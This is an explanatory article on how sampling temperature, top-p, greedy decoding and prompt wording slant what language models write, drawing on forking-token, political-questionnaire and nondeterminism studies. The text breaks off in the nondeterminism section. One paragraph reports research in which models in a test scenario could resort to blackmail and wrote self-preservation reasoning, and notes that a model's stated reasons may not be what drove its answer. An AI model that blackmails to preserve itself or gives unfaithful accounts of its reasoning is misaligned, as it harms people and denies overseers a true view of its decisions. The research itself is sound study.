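# How sampling randomness and small prompt choices bias the text that language models write

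## How a language model picks its words, and when a difference counts as bias

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Given some text, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. A second procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. This choice usually involves a random draw, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities also depend on the exact words that came before, so two people who ask for the same thing in different words may get consistently different answers. When the answer is an argument, these differences can affect its position and which reasons it includes.

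### From the prompt to a list of probabilities

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the prediction step with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be positive or negative. In a four-word version, "all" scores 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to one. "All" gets 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%.

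If the program picks "all", it appends the word, and the model computes new probabilities for what follows "So long and thanks for all". If it had picked "your", every later calculation would have been based on a different text. Most such differences fade, but some words set the direction of an essay. Researchers call a token a forking token if replacing it with another likely token changes the outcome of the whole text.

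The prompt is the text that the model starts from, and more than one person may have written it. The user types the user prompt, which follows a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer puts before every conversation and that the user usually does not see. Jurafsky and Martin describe the system prompt as "silently prepended" to the user's text, and mention that the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, with sentences about tone, length and the use of bullet points. The model receives both prompts as a single string, so a developer's remark about tone affects the same probabilities as the user's question does.

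A template is a fixed prompt with a slot for each new topic. The textbook has one for sorting reviews, which asks whether the review in the slot is negative or positive, then lists the two permitted answers, "Positive" first. Anyone who runs it on 10,000 reviews repeats that wording and that order of answers 10,000 times. The repetition matters because small changes in wording can have large effects, a problem that *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls prompt sensitivity. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the problem mathematically, treating writing as a random process that starts from the prompt and depends on that starting point.

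### From probabilities to a word

Decoding is the procedure for choosing a token based on the probabilities. The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In the textbook's example, it writes "all" every time. Jurafsky and Martin point out that greedy decoding always produces the same string from the same model and context, and that the text tends to be generic and repetitive. It also may not find the most probable text as a whole, since a slightly less likely word now may lead to much likelier ones later.

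The alternative is to sample, drawing "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33% of the time, and so on. But plain sampling sometimes picks unsuitable tokens. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3%, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and the model bases the rest of the text partly on it. Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before sampling.

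One way is temperature. The program divides every score by a number T before it applies the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In this formula, zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all tokens j. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while lower values widen the gaps between tokens and higher values narrow them. In the four-word example, "all" rises from 44% to 59% at temperature 0.5 and to 95% at 0.1, while at temperature 10 all four words lie between 23% and 27%. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result and is easier to do by hand. The order of the tokens never changes, and no token's probability drops to zero. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero".

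Top-k and top-p remove tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Because k is fixed, top-k can keep too many tokens or too few. After "The capital of France is", only one continuation makes sense, but top-k still keeps k − 1 others. At the start of a story, the same k may exclude good openings. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, varies the number of tokens by keeping the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced it as a middle way between maximization, which gave text with too little variety, and pure sampling, which gave incoherent text. In an example from Google Cloud's *Adjust parameter values*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so a top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C.

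### Ten thousand essays

Suppose a model is about to start an essay on a proposed tourist tax. It assigns a 60% probability to a word that leads to a favourable argument and 40% to a word that leads to a critical one. A template inserts the names of 10,000 towns into the prompt, one at a time, and these probabilities are the same for every town.

| Setting | Favourable / critical | Expected essays out of 10,000 |
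|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60 / 40 | 6,000 and 4,000 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69 / 31 | about 6,900 and 3,100 |
| Temperature 2 | 55 / 45 | about 5,500 and 4,500 |
| Greedy decoding | 100 / 0 | 10,000 and 0 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 100 / 0 | 10,000 and 0 |

At temperature 0.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/T = 2, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and the favourable word's share rises to 69%. At temperature 2, the square roots are 0.775 and 0.632, and its share falls to 55%. A top-p of 0.5 excludes the critical word because the favourable word alone already holds more than half of the probability. A top-p of 0.7 keeps both words and the 60/40 split. The number of critical essays therefore jumps from zero to 4,000 as soon as top-p rises above 0.6.

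People mostly choose greedy decoding or a low top-p to reduce randomness, for good reasons such as repeatable results and fewer strange sentences. In this example, those settings also make the model write the somewhat more likely option every time. Aboulalaâ gives the general principle that if a continuation is correct in 45% of such contexts, a program that always writes it over-represents it.

Milder settings can also eliminate the minority option when the lean is stronger. Aboulalaâ cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as reporting a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. These values change a 60/40 split only modestly, to 66/34. With an 86/14 split, temperature, which is conventionally applied first, raises the majority's share to a little over 95%. That exceeds the top-p cutoff, so top-p removes the minority option, and the model writes no critical essays instead of one in seven.

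The example is simpler than real writing because a single word settles the stance. In an actual essay, the stance may depend on many words, and a later sentence can reverse the argument. When a template covers many different issues, the model will also lean one way on some and the other way on others. Greedy decoding would then exaggerate each lean separately, and the totals might still look balanced. Only experiments can show how far decoding shifts the stance of real texts.

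Users do not always control these settings. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set temperature to 1.0 by default for programmers who use their models, but do not disclose what their own chat products use. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0.0 for coding, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for poetry, while Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the value at 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse results. Some developers have removed the choice. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Users of these models cannot switch to greedy decoding, so the prompt is the main thing they can vary. The lean toward some responses may still be stronger than it once was, because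 the later stages of training reward the responses that people prefer and so concentrate probability on them.

### Noise that averages out and slant that does not

At temperature 1, an essay on the tourist tax has a 40% chance of being critical. A batch of ten will have six favourable essays on average, but about one batch in six will have a critical majority. In a batch of 10,000, the favourable count will nearly always be within 100 of 6,000. Differences between outputs from the same model, prompt and settings are called sampling noise. This noise can matter a great deal to someone who reads a single essay, but it barely affects the proportions in a large batch.

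The 60% itself remains however many essays the model writes. Suppose that changing "tourist tax" to "visitor levy" in the template lowered the share of favourable essays to 45%. A batch of 10,000 essays from either template would give that template's percentage to within a point, but someone who saw only one batch could not detect the 15-point difference. A consistent tendency like this, towards one stance or one selection of reasons, is a slant. It comes from a choice that somebody made once and the program then repeated, so generating another 10,000 essays from the same template only gives a more precise measurement of it.

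Greedy decoding makes the slant harder to notice, since it takes away the noise that might have hinted at an alternative. A careful user who runs one prompt fifty times to check the answer should get the same essay fifty times, and may take that for reliability. Fixing the seed, the number that starts off the random draws, has a similar effect: one chance result comes back whenever the same prompt does. (Google Cloud describes this as a best effort and does not guarantee identical output.)

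An experiment with random numbers shows the difference between noise and slant. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, asked models for numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The 510 numbers they collected from ChatGPT running GPT-4 were far from evenly spread, and more draws from the same distribution would only have made the unevenness clearer. With smaller models, whose probabilities they could read directly, they put up to ten example numbers in the prompt and ran each test ten times with freshly drawn examples. The resulting distributions differed considerably from one set of examples to the next, although every set came from the same even distribution and was equally valid. More examples generally reduced the differences. These models are old by now, and picking a number is different from taking a side in a debate, but the study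 could measure error against a known target, which isn't possible for an essay on a tourist tax.

### What counts as bias

Without a target, the word "bias" needs a careful definition. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, says that a consensus definition for language models is surprisingly hard to find and may not exist. Resnik follows Adcock and Collier's framework for valid measurement, in which a researcher gathers the loose meanings people attach to a concept, settles on one explicit definition, and then makes it measurable. The loose meanings of bias include discriminatory decisions, generalizations about groups, and advice that marginalizes some perspectives. For the explicit definition, Resnik draws on a psychology dictionary, which defines bias as "an inclination or predisposition for or against something".

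A measurable definition of bias compares what a system tends to produce regardless of the input with what it produces for a particular input. Resnik defines bias as 1/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two probability distributions, a measure of how far one departs from the other. A program that wrote favourable essays at the same rate whatever the prompt would have a D of zero and therefore infinite bias.

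This measure gives the wrong result for effects of wording, because a model whose stance flipped with every rephrasing would depend heavily on its input and so would score as hardly biased. The result also depends on which prompts are used, since measuring what a system does regardless of input requires averaging over some collection of prompts, and a different collection would give a different average. Resnik offers the formula as a first pass in an article about the prejudices that models absorb from human writing, a subject it fits better. The article's distinction between predisposition and harm does apply well to wording effects. Resnik treats predisposition as value-free and present in anything that learns, and harm as a separate question that requires a judgement about what is acceptable. On this point Resnik cites Blodgett and colleagues (2020), who call the analysis of bias "an inherently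 normative process".

Bias here means a consistent tendency that another equally reasonable choice would have removed or reversed. The choice may be a temperature, a line in a system prompt or a noun in a template. A single critical essay does not count as bias, because a second request might have produced a supportive one. A 15-point gap between prompts that say "tourist tax" and prompts that say "visitor levy" does count, if both are fair names for the same charge. A tendency can be bias even if nobody intended it and the essays contain nothing false.

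The "equally reasonable" part of this definition is difficult to apply. A request for an essay against the tax is not an alternative to a request for an essay about it, since the user who gets a critical essay has asked for one. It is less clear whether a request to "explain the concerns about the tax" counts as an alternative. Someone has to decide which prompts are requests for the same thing, so the definition still depends on Blodgett's normative judgement, though to a lesser extent.

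No prompt is neutral enough to serve as a baseline for measuring bias. A prompt without a system prompt still has its own wording, and leaving the system prompt out is itself a choice. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but those already reflect its training and the phrasing of the request. Even an equal split between favourable and critical essays is a decision about what readers should get, and a poor one where the evidence lies mostly on one side. A study can measure how much the results of two defensible choices differ, but deciding which is biased, and by how much, requires an argument about what the essays should look like.

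## One sampled word that changes the conclusion

Researchers can test whether real texts contain forking tokens like the one in the tourist-tax example. They go back to a word the model wrote, replace it with another it might have drawn, and let the model finish the text many times from there. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and proposed a systematic way to find these tokens, called Forking Paths Analysis. The paper tested the method on one model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Later studies use newer models and correct part of the result but build on the same procedure.

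### Swapping one token at a time

The model first writes a base text by greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers record the possible next tokens and their probabilities. They then try each token that had a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten per position. For each of these, they keep the base text up to that point, add the token, and have the model sample 30 continuations. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the final answer from each finished text.

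Suppose that the base text is an essay on the tourist tax, and that the next word is either "boost", with a probability of 70%, or "burden", with 30%. Of the 30 essays that continue from "boost", 27 favour the tax. Of the 30 that continue from "burden", only 6 do. Before the model picks the word, the chance of a favourable essay is

0.7 × 27/30 + 0.3 × 6/30 = 0.69

The chance rises to 90% if the model writes "boost" and falls to 20% if it writes "burden", so this is a forking token. A choice between "big" and "large" would probably have left it near 69% either way. (The published method also weights each continuation by its own probability.)

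Repeating this at every position gives a curve of the expected outcome as the text grows. A statistical model then detects any abrupt changes, called change points. It divides the curve into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of at least one change point. Bigelow and colleagues counted a text as having a change point when the odds were above nine to one. Analysing one base text took about a million tokens, so they covered only about 30 texts per task.

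### An actress and a parenthesis

In one of the study's questions, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens of the base text, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Token 34, where the text names the actress, is "Mia". After that, nearly all continuations answer Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to completely different answers. The first error also led to a second, as the base text goes on to credit Sara with a film she did not appear in.

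The finished text gives a reader little reason to suspect any of this. When the researchers prompted the model for its confidence at the end, it assigned nearly 100% to Mia Sara. Yet Robin Tunney was the most common answer when they sampled 300 responses to the same question from scratch.

In answering a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer. For the first digit of the result, however, it gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. Greedy decoding therefore always takes the 9 and continues to 9.8, the familiar value for gravity at the Earth's surface. Sampling at temperature 1 would have written the 8 nearly three times in ten.

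In a school maths problem about electricity use, the model's most common final answer depended on what followed the words "weekly consumption". It was $3,528 after an opening parenthesis, which starts an aside about units, and $504 after the word "by". Both are wrong. The correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start but no longer was by that point. Since $3,528 is seven times $504, the parenthesis may have affected whether the model multiplied by the days of the week one time too many, though the study does not establish this.

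*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), a later paper, describes a method that branches a model's solutions to competition maths problems at selected tokens. The most frequent branching tokens were also small symbols: digits, variables and signs such as "=" and "−". On one set of problems, 83% of the branching points fell in the middle of a key reasoning step or right after one. A parenthesis in such a place looks less arbitrary, because the next few tokens determine the result of a calculation.

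Token probabilities don't reliably show where the forks are. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's probability and whether it marked a change point, and many of the clearest forks were at tokens the model had given a very high probability. Looking for positions where several tokens are plausible doesn't work well either. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that this often picks out variants of the same word, such as "company" and "company's". To find out whether a choice matters, researchers have to let the model continue from each option, which takes much more computation than checking probabilities.

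### Few forks in stories

The share of texts with at least one change point differed widely between the seven tasks:

| Task | What the model had to do | Texts with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need several linked facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
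| GSM8k | Solve maths problems without answer options | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a five-sentence story | 7% |
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after some turns | 0% |

The highest figure overstates how often a single word changes the reasoning. In the last-letter task, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final letters, and then the curve jumped because the text now contained the answer. MMLU and AQuA also had many change points close to the end. The percentages therefore count both forks in the reasoning and points where the model states its result. In the coin task, the outcome was usually settled from the first token.

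The 7% for stories is the most relevant figure for essays, because story writing was the only open-ended task. It corresponds to about two stories out of 30. Forks should have been easy to spot, because the researchers supplied the first sentence and required the model to end with one of two given sentences. A fork would have shown up as a switch from one ending to the other. Instead, the probabilities of the two endings often drifted gradually as the story went on, much more often than in the other tasks. If essays behave like these stories, most of them will acquire their stance over many words. Thirty stories are too few for a precise estimate, though, and the true share of stories with a fork could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

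### Small chances over a long text

Change points describe the path that the base text actually took. The researchers also estimated how likely the model was to leave that path if it sampled its words. For this they borrowed survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. The hazard at a position is the combined probability of all the tokens there that would clearly change the outcome. The threshold for a clear change was high: an even split between two answers would have to become roughly 92 to 8. The probability that a text of T tokens gets through without any fork is

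S(T) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

where h₁ is the hazard at the first token, h₂ the hazard at the second, and so on. The paper prints a different formula, one minus the product of the hazards. This is presumably a slip, since with small hazards it would give values close to 1, while the curves in the paper fall steadily as the standard formula predicts.

If a 400-token essay (about 300 words) has a 0.5% hazard of a fork at each token, the chance of no fork is 0.995^400, or about 13%. After the first 100 tokens, it is 61%. Real hazards are uneven because the method ignores alternatives with a probability below 5%, which makes the hazard zero at most positions and at least 5% at the others. But a hazard of 5% at 40 positions and zero at the other 360 also gives about a 13% chance of no fork.

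The average survival rates in the study were similarly low, from 13% for MMLU to 33% for AQuA. The rates were 27% for stories and 20% for coin flips, even though these two tasks had the fewest change points. An alternative with a probability of 6% can reverse the answer and still barely move the curve for the base text, since the model would write something else 94% of the time. Many such alternatives together can still make the survival rate low.

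With a survival rate of 13%, the share of sampled texts that reach a different conclusion can be below 87%. A fork may turn a near-certain "yes" into an even split, so half of the texts still end in "yes". A later fork may also lead back to the original answer.

### What remains with more samples

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of the share that favour the tourist tax. If the true share is half, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. Estimates at two neighbouring positions with the same true share will typically differ by about 13 points, so a curve over hundreds of tokens will have many jumps that are only sampling noise.

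In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the movement was this kind of noise. They used 100 multiple-choice questions and two small models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. At each position they sampled 200 continuations for every likely token, and up to 1,000 for two of the questions. With that many samples, most of the jumps disappeared. The curves became smooth, staying flat or drifting slowly for long stretches, with only a few sharp changes.

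The noise also shrank at the rate that chance alone would produce. The typical error of a sampled share is proportional to 1/√S, where S is the number of continuations, so halving the error takes four times as many continuations. In the example above, the error falls from 9 percentage points with 30 continuations to 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this relationship has a slope of −0.5, and the measured slope was −0.49.

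The forks that remained were real and narrow. When the researchers sampled at every sixteenth token instead of every fourth, their error near the forks more than doubled, and they had in effect missed them. So single words, or at least very short stretches of text, can change an outcome, but most words do not. (An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft, under human direction.)

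This weakens the 2024 results without overturning them. The original change-point model was meant to ignore brief fluctuations, and a collapse as complete as the one from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara is far too large to be noise. But the 2024 paper mentions false alarms in texts where little was happening, which its researchers reduced by adjusting the model by hand. *Forking Fast* did not retest the GPT-3.5 texts, so it is unclear how many of the change points in the table would hold up.

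### From words to sentences

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, so testing every token takes a lot of compute. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead. They removed a sentence from the reasoning, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the outcomes. The model often restated the removed idea a few lines later, so they also counted how many times they had to remove it before it stopped coming back. In a scenario where models could resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation took few removals to eliminate and hardly affected the decision, while sentences that set out a plan affected it more. The reasons a model writes for its conclusion may therefore not be the ones that led to it.

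Another of their experiments shows how a text can be slanted even though no single word or sentence is responsible. The researchers gave a DeepSeek reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and let the model continue each time.

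The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence, because the hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to bring up and whether to reconsider. These models often begin a correction with "Wait", and that word appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. A phrase in an essay prompt could also shift an argument gradually, so that no single sentence is where it goes wrong.

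The same study also had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job. Each résumé stayed the same while the name changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Some sentences in the model's reasoning reliably pushed the decision one way. Calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, made a "no" more likely. The more a type of sentence favoured an interview, the more often it tended to appear for Black women's names relative to White men's, though the correlation was modest (0.25). On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between these two groups, although this was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The researchers chose these résumés because the model's answers to them varied, so the results are weak evidence about clear-cut cases.

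Once a text takes a position, it tends to keep it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with 240 short moral scenarios. They inserted the verdict that the model gave less often into the conversation, as if the model had already given it, and then asked for a verdict again. The models returned to their usual verdict only 53% as often as they gave it in fresh answers, and 37% to 40% as often when the planted verdict came with a written rationale. For example, a model that gave its usual verdict in 80 of 100 fresh answers would return to it about 42 times after a bare verdict and about 30 times after one with reasons. The experiment tested second answers in a conversation, but it suggests why a model might not correct an unlucky draw early in an essay.

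### Seeing many paths at once

Users normally see one answer and cannot tell which others were likely. Two tools from 2026 display many answers together. Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) built one of them, TreeTracer, to look for bias, and describe it in *Exposing the Unsaid*. It samples hundreds of texts and merges them into one branching diagram, a method they call stochastic path aggregation. Texts that begin alike share a branch and split where their wording differs.

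A user gives TreeTracer a template and two lists of words to fill its slot, such as men's and women's names. In the published tests, it inserted 15 words from each list and sampled 15 texts per word, or 225 texts per list. It can also calculate a word's probability under either list, even if the model never sampled that word. After "wants to become a", one model was about equally likely to write "lawyer" for both sets of names, but "professional" leaned towards men's names by 69 to 31.

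One test covered reasons as well as single words. Its prompt gave a larger model a role, such as husband or sister, and asked it to describe an ideal chief executive. Male roles led to branches about vision and strategic thinking, and female roles to branches about empathy and kindness. But TreeTracer cuts off every text after its first sentence, so it cannot show how an argument develops or concludes. It also does not test small changes in the rest of the prompt, and only seven students took part in its user study.

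In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool, GROVE, in three studies with 40 to 47 participants each. The graph helped people judge which of two sets of texts was more varied, but a plain list worked better for finding specific differences. The graph was most useful for short texts with a similar structure, so it would be less useful for most essays.

### How far this applies to arguments

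The evidence that one sampled word can reverse an essay's conclusion is indirect, because none of these studies resampled an argumentative essay word by word and measured how its stance changed. Forking Paths Analysis and *Forking Fast* mostly dealt with questions that have a short final answer, and the five-sentence stories had only two permitted endings. *Forking Fast* lists open-ended outcomes, longer texts and larger models as untested.

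In the closest experiment with free text, from *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short love story about a nurse and supplied the opening "At the altar, the nurse and". With "her partner" added, the average score for a male nurse was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with "his partner" it was 0.867. Changing that one word changed most of the stories, but in some of the "his partner" stories the model introduced a new male character and made the nurse a woman.

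However, Rios-Sialer chose the pronoun, and the model would rarely have written "his" on its own. When the model continued the opening freely, the score for a male nurse was only 0.023. "His" would probably have fallen below the 5% threshold in Forking Paths Analysis. The experiment shows that one word can redirect a story, but it doesn't show that random sampling often does this.

Moral judgements better show how often chance changes a verdict. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked who was at fault. They ran each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.4. Depending on the model, the verdict varied in 4% to 13% of cases, mostly morally ambiguous ones. The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model chose a side in its first few words and then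 had to justify it. Many essays that people request from models also state the thesis first. However, the researchers didn't examine individual tokens, and a one-paragraph explanation gives a model little room to reverse its verdict.

Testing essays properly would require measuring stance instead of the final answer, and ideally recording which reasons each version includes. It would also take a lot of computation. Sampling 30 continuations from every position in a 400-token essay, at an average of 200 tokens each, would take 2.4 million tokens, even if only one token per position is likely enough to try. With the 200 continuations that *Forking Fast* used to separate forks from noise, the total would be 16 million, and an essay twice as long would need four times as many.

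## Temperature settings in political tests and in repeated legal questions

Testing an essay from every word onwards takes far more computation than changing the temperature for the whole output and measuring its political leaning. Several groups of researchers have done the latter, mostly with questionnaires, and their results seem to conflict on whether temperature matters. Many users avoid the question by setting the temperature to zero, expecting the same request to get the same answer every time, but the answer often still varies. On a hard legal question, it may even switch from one side to the other.

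### One questionnaire at many temperatures

The Political Compass Test, a common instrument, is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". The respondent picks one of four answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website turns the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

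In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave this test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested each model with no assigned role and with five personas, one for each corner of the compass and a centrist. For every role, they drew 300 versions of the prompt, which differed in language, instructions, answer labels and the order of the options, among other things. Order matters because a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score +4.36 on the social axis and look authoritarian. Reversing the options in half of the prompts cancels this effect.

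In the main experiment, the researchers read off the probabilities that the models gave to the four answers and calculated the average score from them. The models wrote no text, so temperature changed only these four probabilities.

The study's "signal" is the spread between the average scores of the different personas. The noise around it has two parts, which a standard formula, the law of total variance, separates:

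Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

Here C is the score on one axis and s is a version of the prompt. The first term is the sampling noise, averaged over prompts. The second is the prompt sensitivity, measured as the variation in the average score between prompts.

As the temperature rose from 0 to 2, the signal fell steadily in all four of the largest models. (The smaller models scored near the centre at every temperature, so the researchers left them out of this analysis.) The total noise stayed about the same, but more of it came from random draws at high temperatures and more from the prompt at low ones. Greedy decoding can therefore look more stable than it is, because it "hides uncertainty inside prompt dependence".

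A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model agrees with a statement 55% of the time under one wording and 45% of the time under another, equally reasonable one. One persona raises agreement to 80%, and an opposing persona lowers it to 20%. Temperature changes these figures as follows:

| Temperature | Agreement under the two wordings | Share of the noise that comes from wording | Gap between the two personas |
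|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% and 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 0.1 | 88% and 12% | 58% | 100 points |
| 0.5 | 60% and 40% | 4% | 88 points |
| 1 | 55% and 45% | 1% | 60 points |
| 2 | 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.3% | 33 points |

The total noise is the same in every row because half of the answers across the two wordings are always "agree". Nearly all of the noise comes from sampling at temperature 1, and all of it comes from the wording at temperature zero. At temperature zero, two people who word the question differently therefore get opposite answers, and each gets the same answer every time they ask.

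The last column shows that the signal falls because the personas' answers become more alike as the probabilities even out. Without a persona, a model's lean should shrink for the same reason.

The effect of temperature depends on the model. The curves for the Gemma models were fairly flat, which Debevc and colleagues interpret as a sign of overconfidence from the later stages of training. If one answer already has 99% of the probability, lowering the temperature changes very little. The Qwen models spread their probability more widely, and greedy decoding shifted much more of their noise from sampling to the choice of prompt.

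The study recommends temperature 1 for such tests, partly because it "maximizes the recoverable ideological signal", but the signal was highest at temperature zero. Its better argument is that temperature 1 does not inflate the dependence on the prompt.

### Averages and single answers

In an earlier study, *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that temperature made almost no difference. They had four small open models generate answers to the same questionnaire, using ten prompts and two values each for temperature, top-k and the number of beams. This gave up to 80 completed tests per model. (Beam search develops several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable one.)

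The researchers then tested whether average scores differed between settings by more than chance would explain. Temperature and top-k had no significant effect on any model, and the number of beams affected only one. None of the three settings mattered on a second political questionnaire, 8 Values. Prompt phrasing strongly affected economic scores but affected social scores less consistently.

A test with only two temperatures can easily miss a modest effect. The analysis of temperature also pooled all ten prompts, so the large differences between prompts counted as noise. The researchers had nearly 2,700 tests after they added versions of the models that they had trained further on other texts. In this larger sample, phrasing had a significant effect on both scores in every model. The first analysis had missed effects on the social scores, so more data might also reveal an effect of temperature.

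The two studies are still compatible because they measured different things. Kamal and colleagues compared average scores, and temperature can make individual answers more variable without moving the average much. Over 62 statements, most random reversals cancel out. According to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the scoring, entirely random answers would produce an economic score with a standard deviation of only about 2 points on a 20-point scale. A model with the same score at two temperatures may still contradict itself far more often at the higher one.

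### Temperature in free text

When a model writes its answer in sentences, temperature affects every word. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, tested this using a program that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents were COVID-19 research articles from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 116 promoted treatments that health regulators did not support, such as hydroxychloroquine, and 991 followed international scientific standards.

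The researchers identified groups of words that tended to occur together on each side and wrote 12 questions about the topics in dispute. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0, answered them at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers then measured how closely the answers resembled articles from the relevant side in meaning and vocabulary. The resemblance was generally weakest at 0.1. With the retrieved articles and a prompt that described the ideology, it peaked at 0.5 and then levelled off. With a plain prompt, it kept rising up to 0.9.

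Temperature had a statistically significant effect on every measure, but prompt type had a larger one. Effect sizes, on a scale with a maximum of 1, were 0.16 to 0.24 for temperature and 0.57 to 0.70 for prompt type. However, the two prompts differed by far more than a few words. One only asked for an accurate answer, while the other named an ideology, described it, listed its typical words and told the model to reflect them.

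A higher temperature brought the text closer to an ideology in this study, whereas the signal fell in the questionnaire study. These results do not necessarily conflict, because resemblance is a poor measure of stance: an answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine shares many words with one that recommends it. Answers that used retrieved articles also became slightly longer at higher temperatures, from about 260 tokens to 269, which may have increased the overlap. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may be insufficient and that human evaluation may be needed. The study is good evidence that temperature affects how much of a source's language ends up in an answer, but weak evidence that it changes the answer's position.

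Debevc and colleagues also tested free-text responses in a smaller English experiment. The models first responded to each statement in their own words and then chose one of the four options. Compared with direct multiple choice, ordinary responses moved the scores 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end, though the margins of error included zero. When the Qwen models reasoned at length first, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. The two experiments shared only 12 prompts per model, so these figures are rough.

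A larger experiment compared Qwen's answers with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the spread of social scores between prompts was a little over half what it was without, and the average economic score was 0.33 points further left. The two modes also used different temperatures and top-p values, so the experiment can't show how much of these differences came from reasoning.

### Why temperature zero still gives different texts

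Identical requests can produce different texts even at temperature zero, though in theory they should not. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

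All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the middle of a sentence about where Feynman was born. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The larger group must have split many more times, since no version occurred more than 78 times.

The differences start with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model does an enormous number of additions for every token.

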